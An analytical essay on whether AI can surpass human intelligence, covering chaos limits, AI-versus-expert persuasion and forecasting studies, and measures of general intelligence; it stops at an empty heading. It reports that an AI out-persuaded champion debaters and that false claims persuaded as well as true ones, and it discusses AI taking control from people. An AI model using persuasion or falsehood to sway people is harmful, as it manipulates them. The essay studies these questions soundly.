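Draughts has a simple kind of ceiling on performance. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his team used computers to find a way to play that guarantees at least a draw from the starting position. No future program, however intelligent, will beat one that plays this way. But as AI Impacts points out, even a solved game leaves room for improvement, because two programs that never lose may still differ in how often they trick a weaker opponent into a mistake.

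Some tests limit how far a machine can outscore people. If a person labels 94.9% of photographs correctly, a machine can score at most 5.1 points higher, and some of that gap may come from photographs with the wrong label. No such limit is known in chess. By 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, which is 676 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, the highest rating any person has reached.

Yudkowsky argues that there is plenty of room above the human range. Brains evolved for hunting and for arguing about who deserves the most meat, he says, so they do science inefficiently. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration, even though the brain has trillions of connections. He adds that if an important insight takes five minutes, a scientist who is awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 a month. Nobody comes close to that rate, but he thinks a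 better-designed mind could.

It would be a strange coincidence if the first species able to do physics were also about as good at it as anything can be. But this argument only concerns how good a mind can be, not how much a better mind could achieve in the world. A mind could be enormously better than ours at thinking and still gain little on tasks where more thinking doesn't help.

### Chaos

The clearest examples of such tasks come from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty about its current state grows exponentially until the forecast is useless.

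Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. A forecaster who wants to see further ahead can measure today's weather more accurately, but the gain is disappointing:

| Measurements better by a factor of | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 |

The extra time in days is 2 × log₂ of the improvement. As with the suitcases and the faster computer, each thousandfold improvement is only about ten doublings, which here adds about 20 days. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days the big simulations do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for that time of year.

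Pinball is even harder to predict. In AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the uncertainty about where the ball is grows about fivefold each time it hits a disc, so after 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. Nobody can launch a ball with an error smaller than the width of an atom, and after 12 bounces even that error would grow to about two centimetres, as large as the discs. A superintelligence therefore could not predict where the ball will go after the twelfth bounce any better than a child could.

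Heninger and Johnson show that intelligence has limits that no amount of computing power removes. It is less clear how much this should reassure people, because chaos often leaves averages predictable. For example, we can predict that next July in London will be warmer than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain on a given day. Heninger and Johnson grant that a superintelligence might be better than we are at finding such patterns.

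Their critics also say that a superhuman AI wouldn't need to predict everything. One reply on LessWrong, under *You can't predict a game of pinball*, argues that the more you can control an outcome, the less you need to forecast it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without a weather forecast. Another, under *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, says that a sensible machine would make plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things, and that there can be ample room above human intelligence without omniscience. The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* likewise accepts the limits on prediction but argues that an AI could outsmart humanity within them.

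The critics seem right that chaos limits people at least as much as it limits machines, so it can't by itself keep a machine from getting ahead, though it can make the lead smaller. AI Impacts point out that if people are already near the ceiling on many important skills, a superintelligence would have less of an advantage over them, and if they are far below it, they should expect to be at a serious disadvantage. So we need to know how close people are to the ceiling on each skill.

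### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named two. They think AI will be a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity, and they reject drawings like Yudkowsky's because they don't think species can be placed on a single line. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI can far surpass people on only a few real-world tasks, as it has in chess. On many others, they say, the world is so random that some error is unavoidable, and people already make little more than that.

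"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and we score forecasters by the squared difference between their forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, and a forecast of 60% scores 0.22. If nobody can know more than that the chance is 70%, the error of 0.21 is unavoidable, and a perfect forecaster beats a decent one by only 0.01.

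But a forecaster who knew the event would happen could say 100% and score 0. The argument therefore depends on whether 70% is the best forecast possible or only the best that people have managed so far. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says that we can't tell from our current position how random the world is. Its example is predicting the shapes of proteins, where progress had stalled at about 40% accuracy until DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Before AlphaFold, someone might have mistaken 40% for the highest accuracy possible.

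### Can AI out-persuade experts?

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

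The researchers went to a lot of trouble to find good human persuaders. Some had come in the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. There were also professional canvassers, who typically had about 10,000 such conversations behind them. These are the average changes in agreement, compared with the control group:

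| Persuaders | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This may have helped a little, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

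The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more people, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

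So the AI had no method of persuasion that the debaters lacked, and on the evidence so far they differ only in degree. That fits the threshold claim well. It fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well, because they accept that people are slow but say that speed doesn't matter in most areas, and here speed helped more than years of debating experience.

In the fourth experiment, people had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a company that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

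None of this refutes the prediction as worded. People lose nothing by changing their answer in a survey, and giving a few pence to a children's charity isn't really acting against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus, pointing out that people often donate to charity willingly. They also allowed the human side simple automated tools, whereas the debaters couldn't even paste in prepared text. A proper test would have to get people to do something they would regret, such as handing over their savings, which researchers have good reasons not to do.

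The experiments do weaken the reason behind the prediction. If trained people were close to the limit of persuasion, an AI couldn't have moved opinions over 50% further than champion debaters did. Since there seems to be plenty of room above experts in changing people's minds, it would be surprising if there were none in persuading them to do something foolish.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. One conversation with a very persuasive AI doesn't seem to change people much for long, though nobody has tested the effect of a hundred.

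Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, because even a superintelligence couldn't predict exactly how each person would respond. That may be true, but the AI didn't need exact predictions to win more people over on average, just as a casino can make money without knowing where the ball will land.

### Can AI out-forecast experts?

Forecasting is closer to the prediction as worded, and the evidence has changed quickly. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting competitions, said people were still better forecasters than AI. It projected that AI could overtake its community of forecasters by April and its professionals by mid-2027.

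On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The hundreds of entrants had to forecast such things as the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

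In July the Forecasting Research Institute had also concluded that AI was probably level with superforecasters, the small group of people with the best forecasting records. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge those 60 days away.

A win in the cup is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world, the questions cover only about four months, and with hundreds of entrants the winner is usually lucky as well as good. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. The cup also gave more points to entrants whose forecasts were close to the truth for longest, which favours a system that can read the news all day.

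The contest also wasn't quite the one Narayanan and Kapoor described, because many of the questions weren't about geopolitics and the AIs weren't competing against trained teams. AI may also be worse at questions that matter more to governments, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on questions like this about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there think it is still behind the best superforecasters.

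So the prediction has held so far, but only just. If superforecasters are near the limit of what anyone can know, AI would catch up with them and stop. But AI would also be level with them for a few months if it was on its way past them. If the best AI systems are still level with superforecasters in two or three years, after large improvements at other tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor were probably right about the ceiling. If AI is well ahead by then, the error that looked unavoidable was due to human limits.

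## Can intelligence be measured on one scale?

An AI system can be far better than people at persuasion, about as good at forecasting and much worse at folding laundry. Judging whether it is more intelligent than people overall requires combining the three results, and the answer may depend on the method used. The continuous view needs a method that isn't arbitrary.

To say that one mind is more intelligent than another, we only need an order, like the finishing positions in a race. Some versions of the view also need distances, like the gaps between the runners' times. Yudkowsky's drawing does, because it shows a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein and a huge one above Einstein.

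### Two agents and a choice of weights

Suppose agent A succeeds at 90% of programming tasks but only 30% of tasks that involve calming down angry customers, while agent B succeeds at 50% and 80%. Agent C succeeds at 95% and 85%. To give each a single score, we have to decide how much each type of task counts:

| | Programming | Customers | Score if weights are 0.7 and 0.3 | Score if weights are 0.3 and 0.7 |
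|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

A beats B with the first set of weights and loses with the second. They tie if programming gets five ninths of the weight. We can't tell from the agents themselves whether it should get more or less than that, and a software company and a call centre would want different agents.

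C is better than the other two systems at both types of task, so we can call it more capable at these tasks whatever weights we choose. C dominates the other two, which means that it does at least as well as they do on every task and better on some.

Dominance gets rarer as the list of tasks grows. If two agents compete at 20 unrelated tasks and each task is a toss-up, the chance that one of them wins all 20 is about one in half a million. Dominance is much more common if agents that are good at one task are usually good at the rest.

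### Weighting every possible task

Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to find weights that don't depend on what anyone happens to care about. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the sentence in which they summed up some 70 earlier definitions: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns this into a formula:

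Υ(agent) = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−*K*(environment)) × *V*(agent, environment)

An environment is a program that takes the agent's actions and sends back what the agent sees next, along with a reward. Noughts and crosses is an environment if the program gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The sum covers every environment that a computer could run and whose total reward can't exceed 1. *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in a given environment, so it measures how well the agent achieves goals there.

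*K* is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count the most. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about 1 in a million.

The result, Υ, is a single number for every possible agent, so any two agents can be ranked, as the continuous view requires. But no program can compute *K* for every environment, so people can only estimate the score.

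The weights also fall so steeply that the score mostly reflects performance in very simple environments. If the shortest program for a realistic kitchen is 1,000 bits longer than the one for a guessing game, the guessing game counts 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much as cooking. An agent that was slightly better than people at a few trivial games and couldn't do anything else might outscore them.

### The choice of reference machine

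The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so to calculate *K* we must first choose a reference machine, the universal machine that runs the programs. A game that takes 50 bits to describe on one machine might take 300 on another.

Mathematicians can often ignore the choice of universal machine. One universal machine can imitate another by running a translation program of some fixed length, so switching machines never lengthens the shortest program for a task by more than that amount. An extra 1,000 bits hardly matters if the program is a billion bits long. But it matters a great deal in Legg and Hutter's sum, where each extra bit halves the weight, so the shortest programs count the most.

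In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer can run, however stupid, there is a reference machine that puts its score as close as we like to the highest possible. The theoretical agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale is the best only relative to one machine, and it can score close to the bottom on another.

An example is easy to build for an agent that answers "no" to everything. We can invent a language in which the one-bit program 0 stands for an environment that gives the full reward to any agent that keeps answering "no". If the agent ever gives another answer, it gets no reward from then on. Every other program in the language consists of ten 1s followed by a program in some ordinary language.

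This language is still universal, because it can express anything the ordinary one can. The first environment has a weight of ½. The weights in the ordinary language add up to at most 1, and the ten extra bits divide each of them by 1,024, so the other environments have a combined weight of less than 0.001. The agent that always says no therefore scores at least 0.5, close to the maximum of about 0.501, while even a brilliant agent scores less than 0.001 if it opens with "yes".

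Nobody would choose this language, but requiring a natural one doesn't solve the problem, because there is no accepted definition of a natural language for this purpose. If we picked the one that ranked people above worms because that seems right, we'd be relying on our own opinion of who is intelligent, which the formula was supposed to replace.

The proof shows that universality alone doesn't settle how people and worms rank. It doesn't show that their ranking would differ between sensible languages, and perhaps it wouldn't.

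Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, because for any way of behaving there is an environment that rewards exactly that behavior and punishes everything else. One agent can therefore dominate another only on a narrower set of tasks, which someone has to choose.

### Measuring how fast a mind learns

François Chollet, then at Google, objects to measuring intelligence by performance alone. He says that with enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. To compare two systems on his measure, we have to account for what each knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the test differs from what it practised.

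Suppose two learners have never seen a certain card game or anything like it. One wins 80% of its games after playing 20, and the other wins 90% after playing two million. The second is better at the game, but the first is more intelligent on Chollet's measure. If we found out that the first learner had in fact played a very similar game for years, its 80% would be much weaker evidence of intelligence.

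Legg and Hutter's measure also favours fast learners to some extent, since an agent misses rewards while it is making mistakes. But an agent whose designer had built in the right answers would score at least as well, and Chollet wouldn't count built-in answers as intelligence.

Chollet uses this to explain why people keep changing their minds about whether chess takes intelligence. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so when a person plays well, we can infer that she is good at learning and could probably have learned something else instead. We can't infer this about a chess program, because most of the intelligence that went into it was its programmers'.

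This seems closer to what people mean by general intelligence than a list of skills does, but it is harder to measure. Chollet designed the original ARC puzzles, the predecessors of ARC-AGI-2, to require only the sort of knowledge that people are born with or pick up very early. But language models are trained on a large part of the internet, and it is hard to say how much of that counts as practice for a given puzzle. Someone also has to choose the range of tasks to be learned. Chollet based his choice on people because he was aiming at a "human-like" form of intelligence, and a different choice could give a different ranking.

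*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes dropping the idea of intelligence as a hidden quality and measuring generality instead, meaning how well a system does on average across a stated mix of tasks. The paper notes that the models with the best scores on ARC puzzles aren't always the ones whose answers people prefer on LMArena, a site where users vote between two models. It also proposes measuring how a system's success falls off as tasks get harder, since two systems can have the same average even if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest.

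One advantage of their proposal is that whoever runs the test has to say where the weights come from. But a hospital and a games company would state different mixes, so they could still rank agents A and B differently.

### The general factor in people

The choice of weights matters less if abilities are positively correlated. They are in people, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this correlation with a single general factor, *g*.

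Some simple mathematics shows how one number can summarise many tests. Suppose there are *n* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, where 0 means that the scores are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The best single summary then accounts for this share of the variation in scores:

share = (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

If people take ten tests whose scores are uncorrelated, a single summary number captures 10% of the variation in their scores, no more than one test would. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.4, it captures 46%, and if the correlation is 1, it captures 100%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the share in people is typically 40–60%. Replacing someone's ten scores with one number would therefore lose about half of the information about how she differs from other people, though the number would still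 be useful for predicting things like exam results and job performance.

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, distinguishes this statistical pattern from the claim that a single capacity in the brain causes it. The pattern is very well established, but its cause is still uncertain. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern could arise without any general capacity. Suppose a mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests share about 25 skills, so their scores have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. Across ten such tests, a general factor would account for 55% of the variance in scores, which is within the range found in people.

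One reason not to expect the same pattern in machines is that their designs can vary much more than human brains do. A general factor also summarises differences in test scores rather than measuring an amount of intelligence. If a drug made everyone as good as the best person at every test, *g* would disappear because no differences would remain, even though nobody had become less intelligent.

Researchers have found something like *g* in mice too, but how abilities vary among mice doesn't tell us how they vary among people, let alone machines. A developer can train a system on nothing but chess, whereas no person has learned only chess. A high IQ score is some evidence that a person will be good at other things because researchers have tested many people on both. It would be the same kind of evidence about an AI only after someone had tested many AIs in the same way.

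### Is there a general factor in AI models?

Several groups have now analyzed AI models' benchmark scores as if they were people's test scores. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the two extreme results they might find: either each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, or one ability explains everything the benchmarks have in common. The actual results are much closer to the second.

In *One Capability or Many?*, published in August, Zhu (2026) used scores from the website Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on every model. Among the 96 model versions with scores on all 12 benchmarks, a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, which gives a share of 81% under the formula above.

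But scores can correlate without a common ability behind them. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models are better at nearly everything, so Zhu repeated the analysis after removing the effect of release date. A large general factor remained, but its share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the real drop could be anywhere from zero to about 33 percentage points.

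Zhu also tested whether three factors predict a model's scores better than a single average does, using four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as handling a bank's customers. The model's average on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in these scores, and the three factors explained 81%. With another family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well, the average did better. So there seems to be more than one ability, but the extra ones improve predictions only slightly.

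Krakauer's April paper found an even larger general factor. It accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, or 77% after he removed the trend over time. He also found signs of specialisation. With the general factor removed, models that were unusually good at competition mathematics were also unusually good at hard science questions, but tended to be worse at school arithmetic and short programming exercises.

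The evidence for the "fall" in his title is weaker. He reports that the factor's share dropped from 92% for models released in the year from March 2023 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length. The second figure comes from only four models, which he accepts is too few to show much. When he added models to the analysis one at a time, using the same four benchmarks, the share stayed above 90%.

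*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, since many of them may be measuring the same thing. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) describes an older study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, where the figure was 65.6% in a much larger sample of 591 models. Kearns's own results suggest that model size explains part of the pattern. According to Zhu, the average correlation in his data fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when he adjusted for model size.

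The exception is *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which extracts eight factors from 60 models and 44 benchmarks, including one for summarising documents and another for social and ethical judgment. Zhu points out that the number of factors depends a lot on the rule for when to stop extracting them. The sample also includes some older models whose developers trained them in unusual ways, and making a model larger did little for most of the eight skills. This fits the idea that abilities correlate in today's leading models because companies build them in similar ways.

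Those companies train similar designs on much the same text and try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks. A company that trained a model only on chemistry could easily break the pattern. The studies are good evidence that one number can rank today's language models fairly well, but not that the number measures a single capacity or would work for other kinds of mind.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

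The research organisation Epoch AI uses this pattern to put AI models on one scale, even when they haven't taken the same tests. Two students who took different exams can be compared if other students took both. Suppose Ann scores 80% on one exam and 30% on a second, and Ben scores 60% on the second and 20% on a third. Ben is probably better than Ann, and the third exam is probably the hardest, although nobody took all three.

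Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all the possible pairs. Their method gives each model one ability, *C*, and each benchmark one difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

If ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. It approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below. The slope determines how quickly the score changes. A computer then looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

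The zero and the units are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. On this scale, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but scores rise much more steeply on ARC-AGI. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index now draws on 41 benchmarks.

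This simple method predicts a lot. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this time, even though they hadn't used time horizons to calculate the scores. Scores on a single benchmark of hard science questions explained 75%. The method also explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks that more than 40 models had taken.

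A single number predicts performance less well when companies specialise. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't really capture what a model can do. They chose one for simplicity and to see whether it would be informative, which it was.

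The distances on the scale are less trustworthy than the order. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the distances come from the S-shaped curve in the formula. On that curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of ability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Another curve might fit the scores just as well and give different distances. IQ has the same problem. Psychologists set its distances by fitting scores to a bell curve, so the 15 points from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as the 15 from 130 to 145.

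This is a serious problem for using such an index to support or refute Yudkowsky's drawing. Even if people had a place on the scale, it wouldn't show whether the gap between two of them was large or small in any deeper sense.

### Why people don't fit on the index

Epoch calculates its index only from AI models' scores. In *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add people to a similar index and got contradictory results. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles.

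In Epoch's formula, a test-taker scores above 50% when their ability is greater than the benchmark's difficulty. If people do well on the puzzles and badly on the science, the science must be more difficult than the puzzles. If a model does the reverse, the opposite must be true. Both can't be true, so no choice of abilities and difficulties gives the right scores for both people and models.

The lab put people on a single scale by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy. But any ranking will fit the results if we first remove the tests that conflict with it.

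The lab then described each person or model by four abilities, roughly for puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-and-answer tests. Four abilities predicted held-back scores much better than one did. Four may not be the right number, though. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and the calculation didn't reach a stable answer until the lab added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as skilled non-experts at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some groups of people differently.

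The contradiction depends on AI's current abilities and may not last. The best models have improved enormously at puzzles. Once a model does better than a person on both the puzzles and the science, a single scale can rank the model and the person on those two tests.

### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that any single scale of general intelligence would be arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, and they accept that it comes in degrees. But to measure it with one number, someone would have to divide the world into types of task, decide how much each type counts, measure performance on all of them and choose a way to combine the results. Someone else could make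 equally reasonable choices and get a very different number.

The first step is harder than in the example of agents A and B, because there is no official list of tasks. People tend to leave out tasks that humans can't do, and we would do badly on a list based on what dolphins can do. For example, we can't sense electric fields in water, and most of our plans would fail at once in the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust.

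Leike and Hutter's proof supports this argument. Legg and Hutter's list is as impartial as a list could be, since it includes every environment a computer can run, but it still doesn't produce a neutral set of weights.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a single scale can lose a huge amount of information, depending on how much abilities vary independently. The loss is fairly small among recent language models, because a model that is better at one task is mostly better at others too. This pattern often fails when AI models are compared with people, as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found. The objection is therefore weakest for comparisons among models, where companies actually use a single scale, and strongest for comparisons between AI and people, which are the subject of the dispute about human-level AI.

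They go too far in saying that, if intelligence were one-dimensional, a single mistake no human would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, would show that an AI was nowhere near our level. This doesn't follow if the scale is based on averages, just as a student can get an easy question wrong and still come top of the class. But they are right that people shouldn't draw conclusions about a system's general ability from one silly mistake or one impressive test.

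### Is a rough ordering enough?

People who worry about superintelligence can accept most of this. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, appeared before Chilson and Schwitzgebel's paper but answers the same kind of objection. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity and that AI research may run into bottlenecks. But they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans are far ahead of chimpanzees, and AI could get ahead of us in the same way.

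AGI Friday makes the point with a parody, "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", which argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human because largeness could mean height, weight or volume, so the idea makes no sense. It is a good parody because we do have to choose a measure to say whether a giraffe is larger than a hippopotamus, but a whale is larger than a mouse on all of them.

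When the gap between two minds is large, their ranking depends little on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose a person beats a chimpanzee by 50 points on 99 types of task and loses by 50 points on one. If all the types count equally, she leads by 49 points on average. The chimpanzee would come out ahead only if the one task it wins had more than half of the total weight. The exact scores are still arbitrary, but nearly any reasonable choice of weights puts the person ahead.

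Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that the 99 and the one are themselves choices. Someone could divide moving through trees into a thousand types of task, by the kind of branch and the distance of the jump, and the chimpanzee would do better at most of them. That is true, but they don't seem to think it makes every comparison hopeless, since they say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric". If so, some pairs of minds can be ranked in a way that doesn't depend much on how we measure.

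The choice of tasks is also much less arbitrary once we have a purpose. If we want to know whether AI could take control away from people, then inventing technology, planning, persuading and making money matter, and jumping between branches doesn't. An AI that was much better than people at those four tasks would be dangerous however well it did at others. People can state this fear without a scale of intelligence, but to justify it they need to show that AI will get that far ahead, and the example of the chimpanzee doesn't show that.

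Intelligence therefore seems to be a lot like size. Some minds are clearly more intelligent than others, so the many-dimensional view is wrong if it means that no two minds can be ranked. But some pairs of minds have no correct order, which makes the continuous view wrong if it means that every mind has a place on one line. Claims about how much more intelligent one mind is than another have the weakest basis, because nobody has found a unit of intelligence that doesn't depend on an assumption about how to measure it.

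An AI far ahead of people overall could still have strange weaknesses. A commenter on AGI Friday's post expects even very capable systems to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb, but thinks they will probably learn to avoid what they are bad at, just as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room. If they do, a test that gave every skill a fixed weight would underrate them, because outside the test they could often choose which skills to rely on.

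## When can an AI system be called smarter than humans?

Nobody has found a natural unit of intelligence, but people still have to decide whether an AI system is smarter than they are, for example when they write a contract or a safety policy. They mostly use one of four rules, often without stating which:

1. The system does better than people at every task.
2. It does better on a weighted average of tasks.
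3. It learns new tasks as quickly as people do from the same experience.
4. It has passed a stated level in one ability that matters.

The answer also depends on the human baseline. The table shows invented scores out of 100 for an AI system and four baselines. The last column shows how many practice games each needs to get good at an unfamiliar card game.

| | Programming | Legal research | Running a shop | Average | Practice games |
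|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 5 | 20 | 30 | 18 | 40 |
| One good programmer | 65 | 20 | 30 | 38 | 40 |
| A specialist for each task | 65 | 70 | 75 | 70 | 40 |
| The best person at each task | 95 | 92 | 95 | 94 | 10 |
| AI system | 90 | 85 | 40 | 72 | 400 |

Suppose the stated level for the fourth rule is 80 in programming. Is the AI system smarter than humans?

| Rule | Median adult | One programmer | Specialists | Best people |
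|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Equal-weighted average | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learning speed | No | No | No | No |
| 80 in programming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The programmer and the specialists write equally good code, but the AI beats the programmer at everything and loses to the shopkeeper. People who say AI is still worse than experts are often comparing it with a whole panel of specialists, which no single person could match either.

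The last row is the same throughout because it doesn't depend on how well people score. If a system that scores 80 can write dangerous software, it is still dangerous when some people score 95.

The first rule, dominance, is so strict that humans don't meet it against chimpanzees, who beat us at a few things. AI systems don't meet it against the median adult, who can make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. In a January note on the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could manage coffee-making tasks up to about two minutes long.

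### How METR measures AI in human time

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure AI ability in human terms. It is expressed as the time a person needs to complete a task, and is roughly an average over many tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI system then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. We can write the curve as:

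chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. For an imaginary system with a horizon of four hours and *b* = 1, the curve gives:

| Time a human expert needs | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
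| 16 hours | 20% |

This system's 80% time horizon is one hour. METR reports the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to a single faulty task.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. The AI usually takes a fraction of that time when it finishes them. Its chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

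*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated the horizon at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and about three and a half hours for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

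### Why the measurement fails above 16 hours

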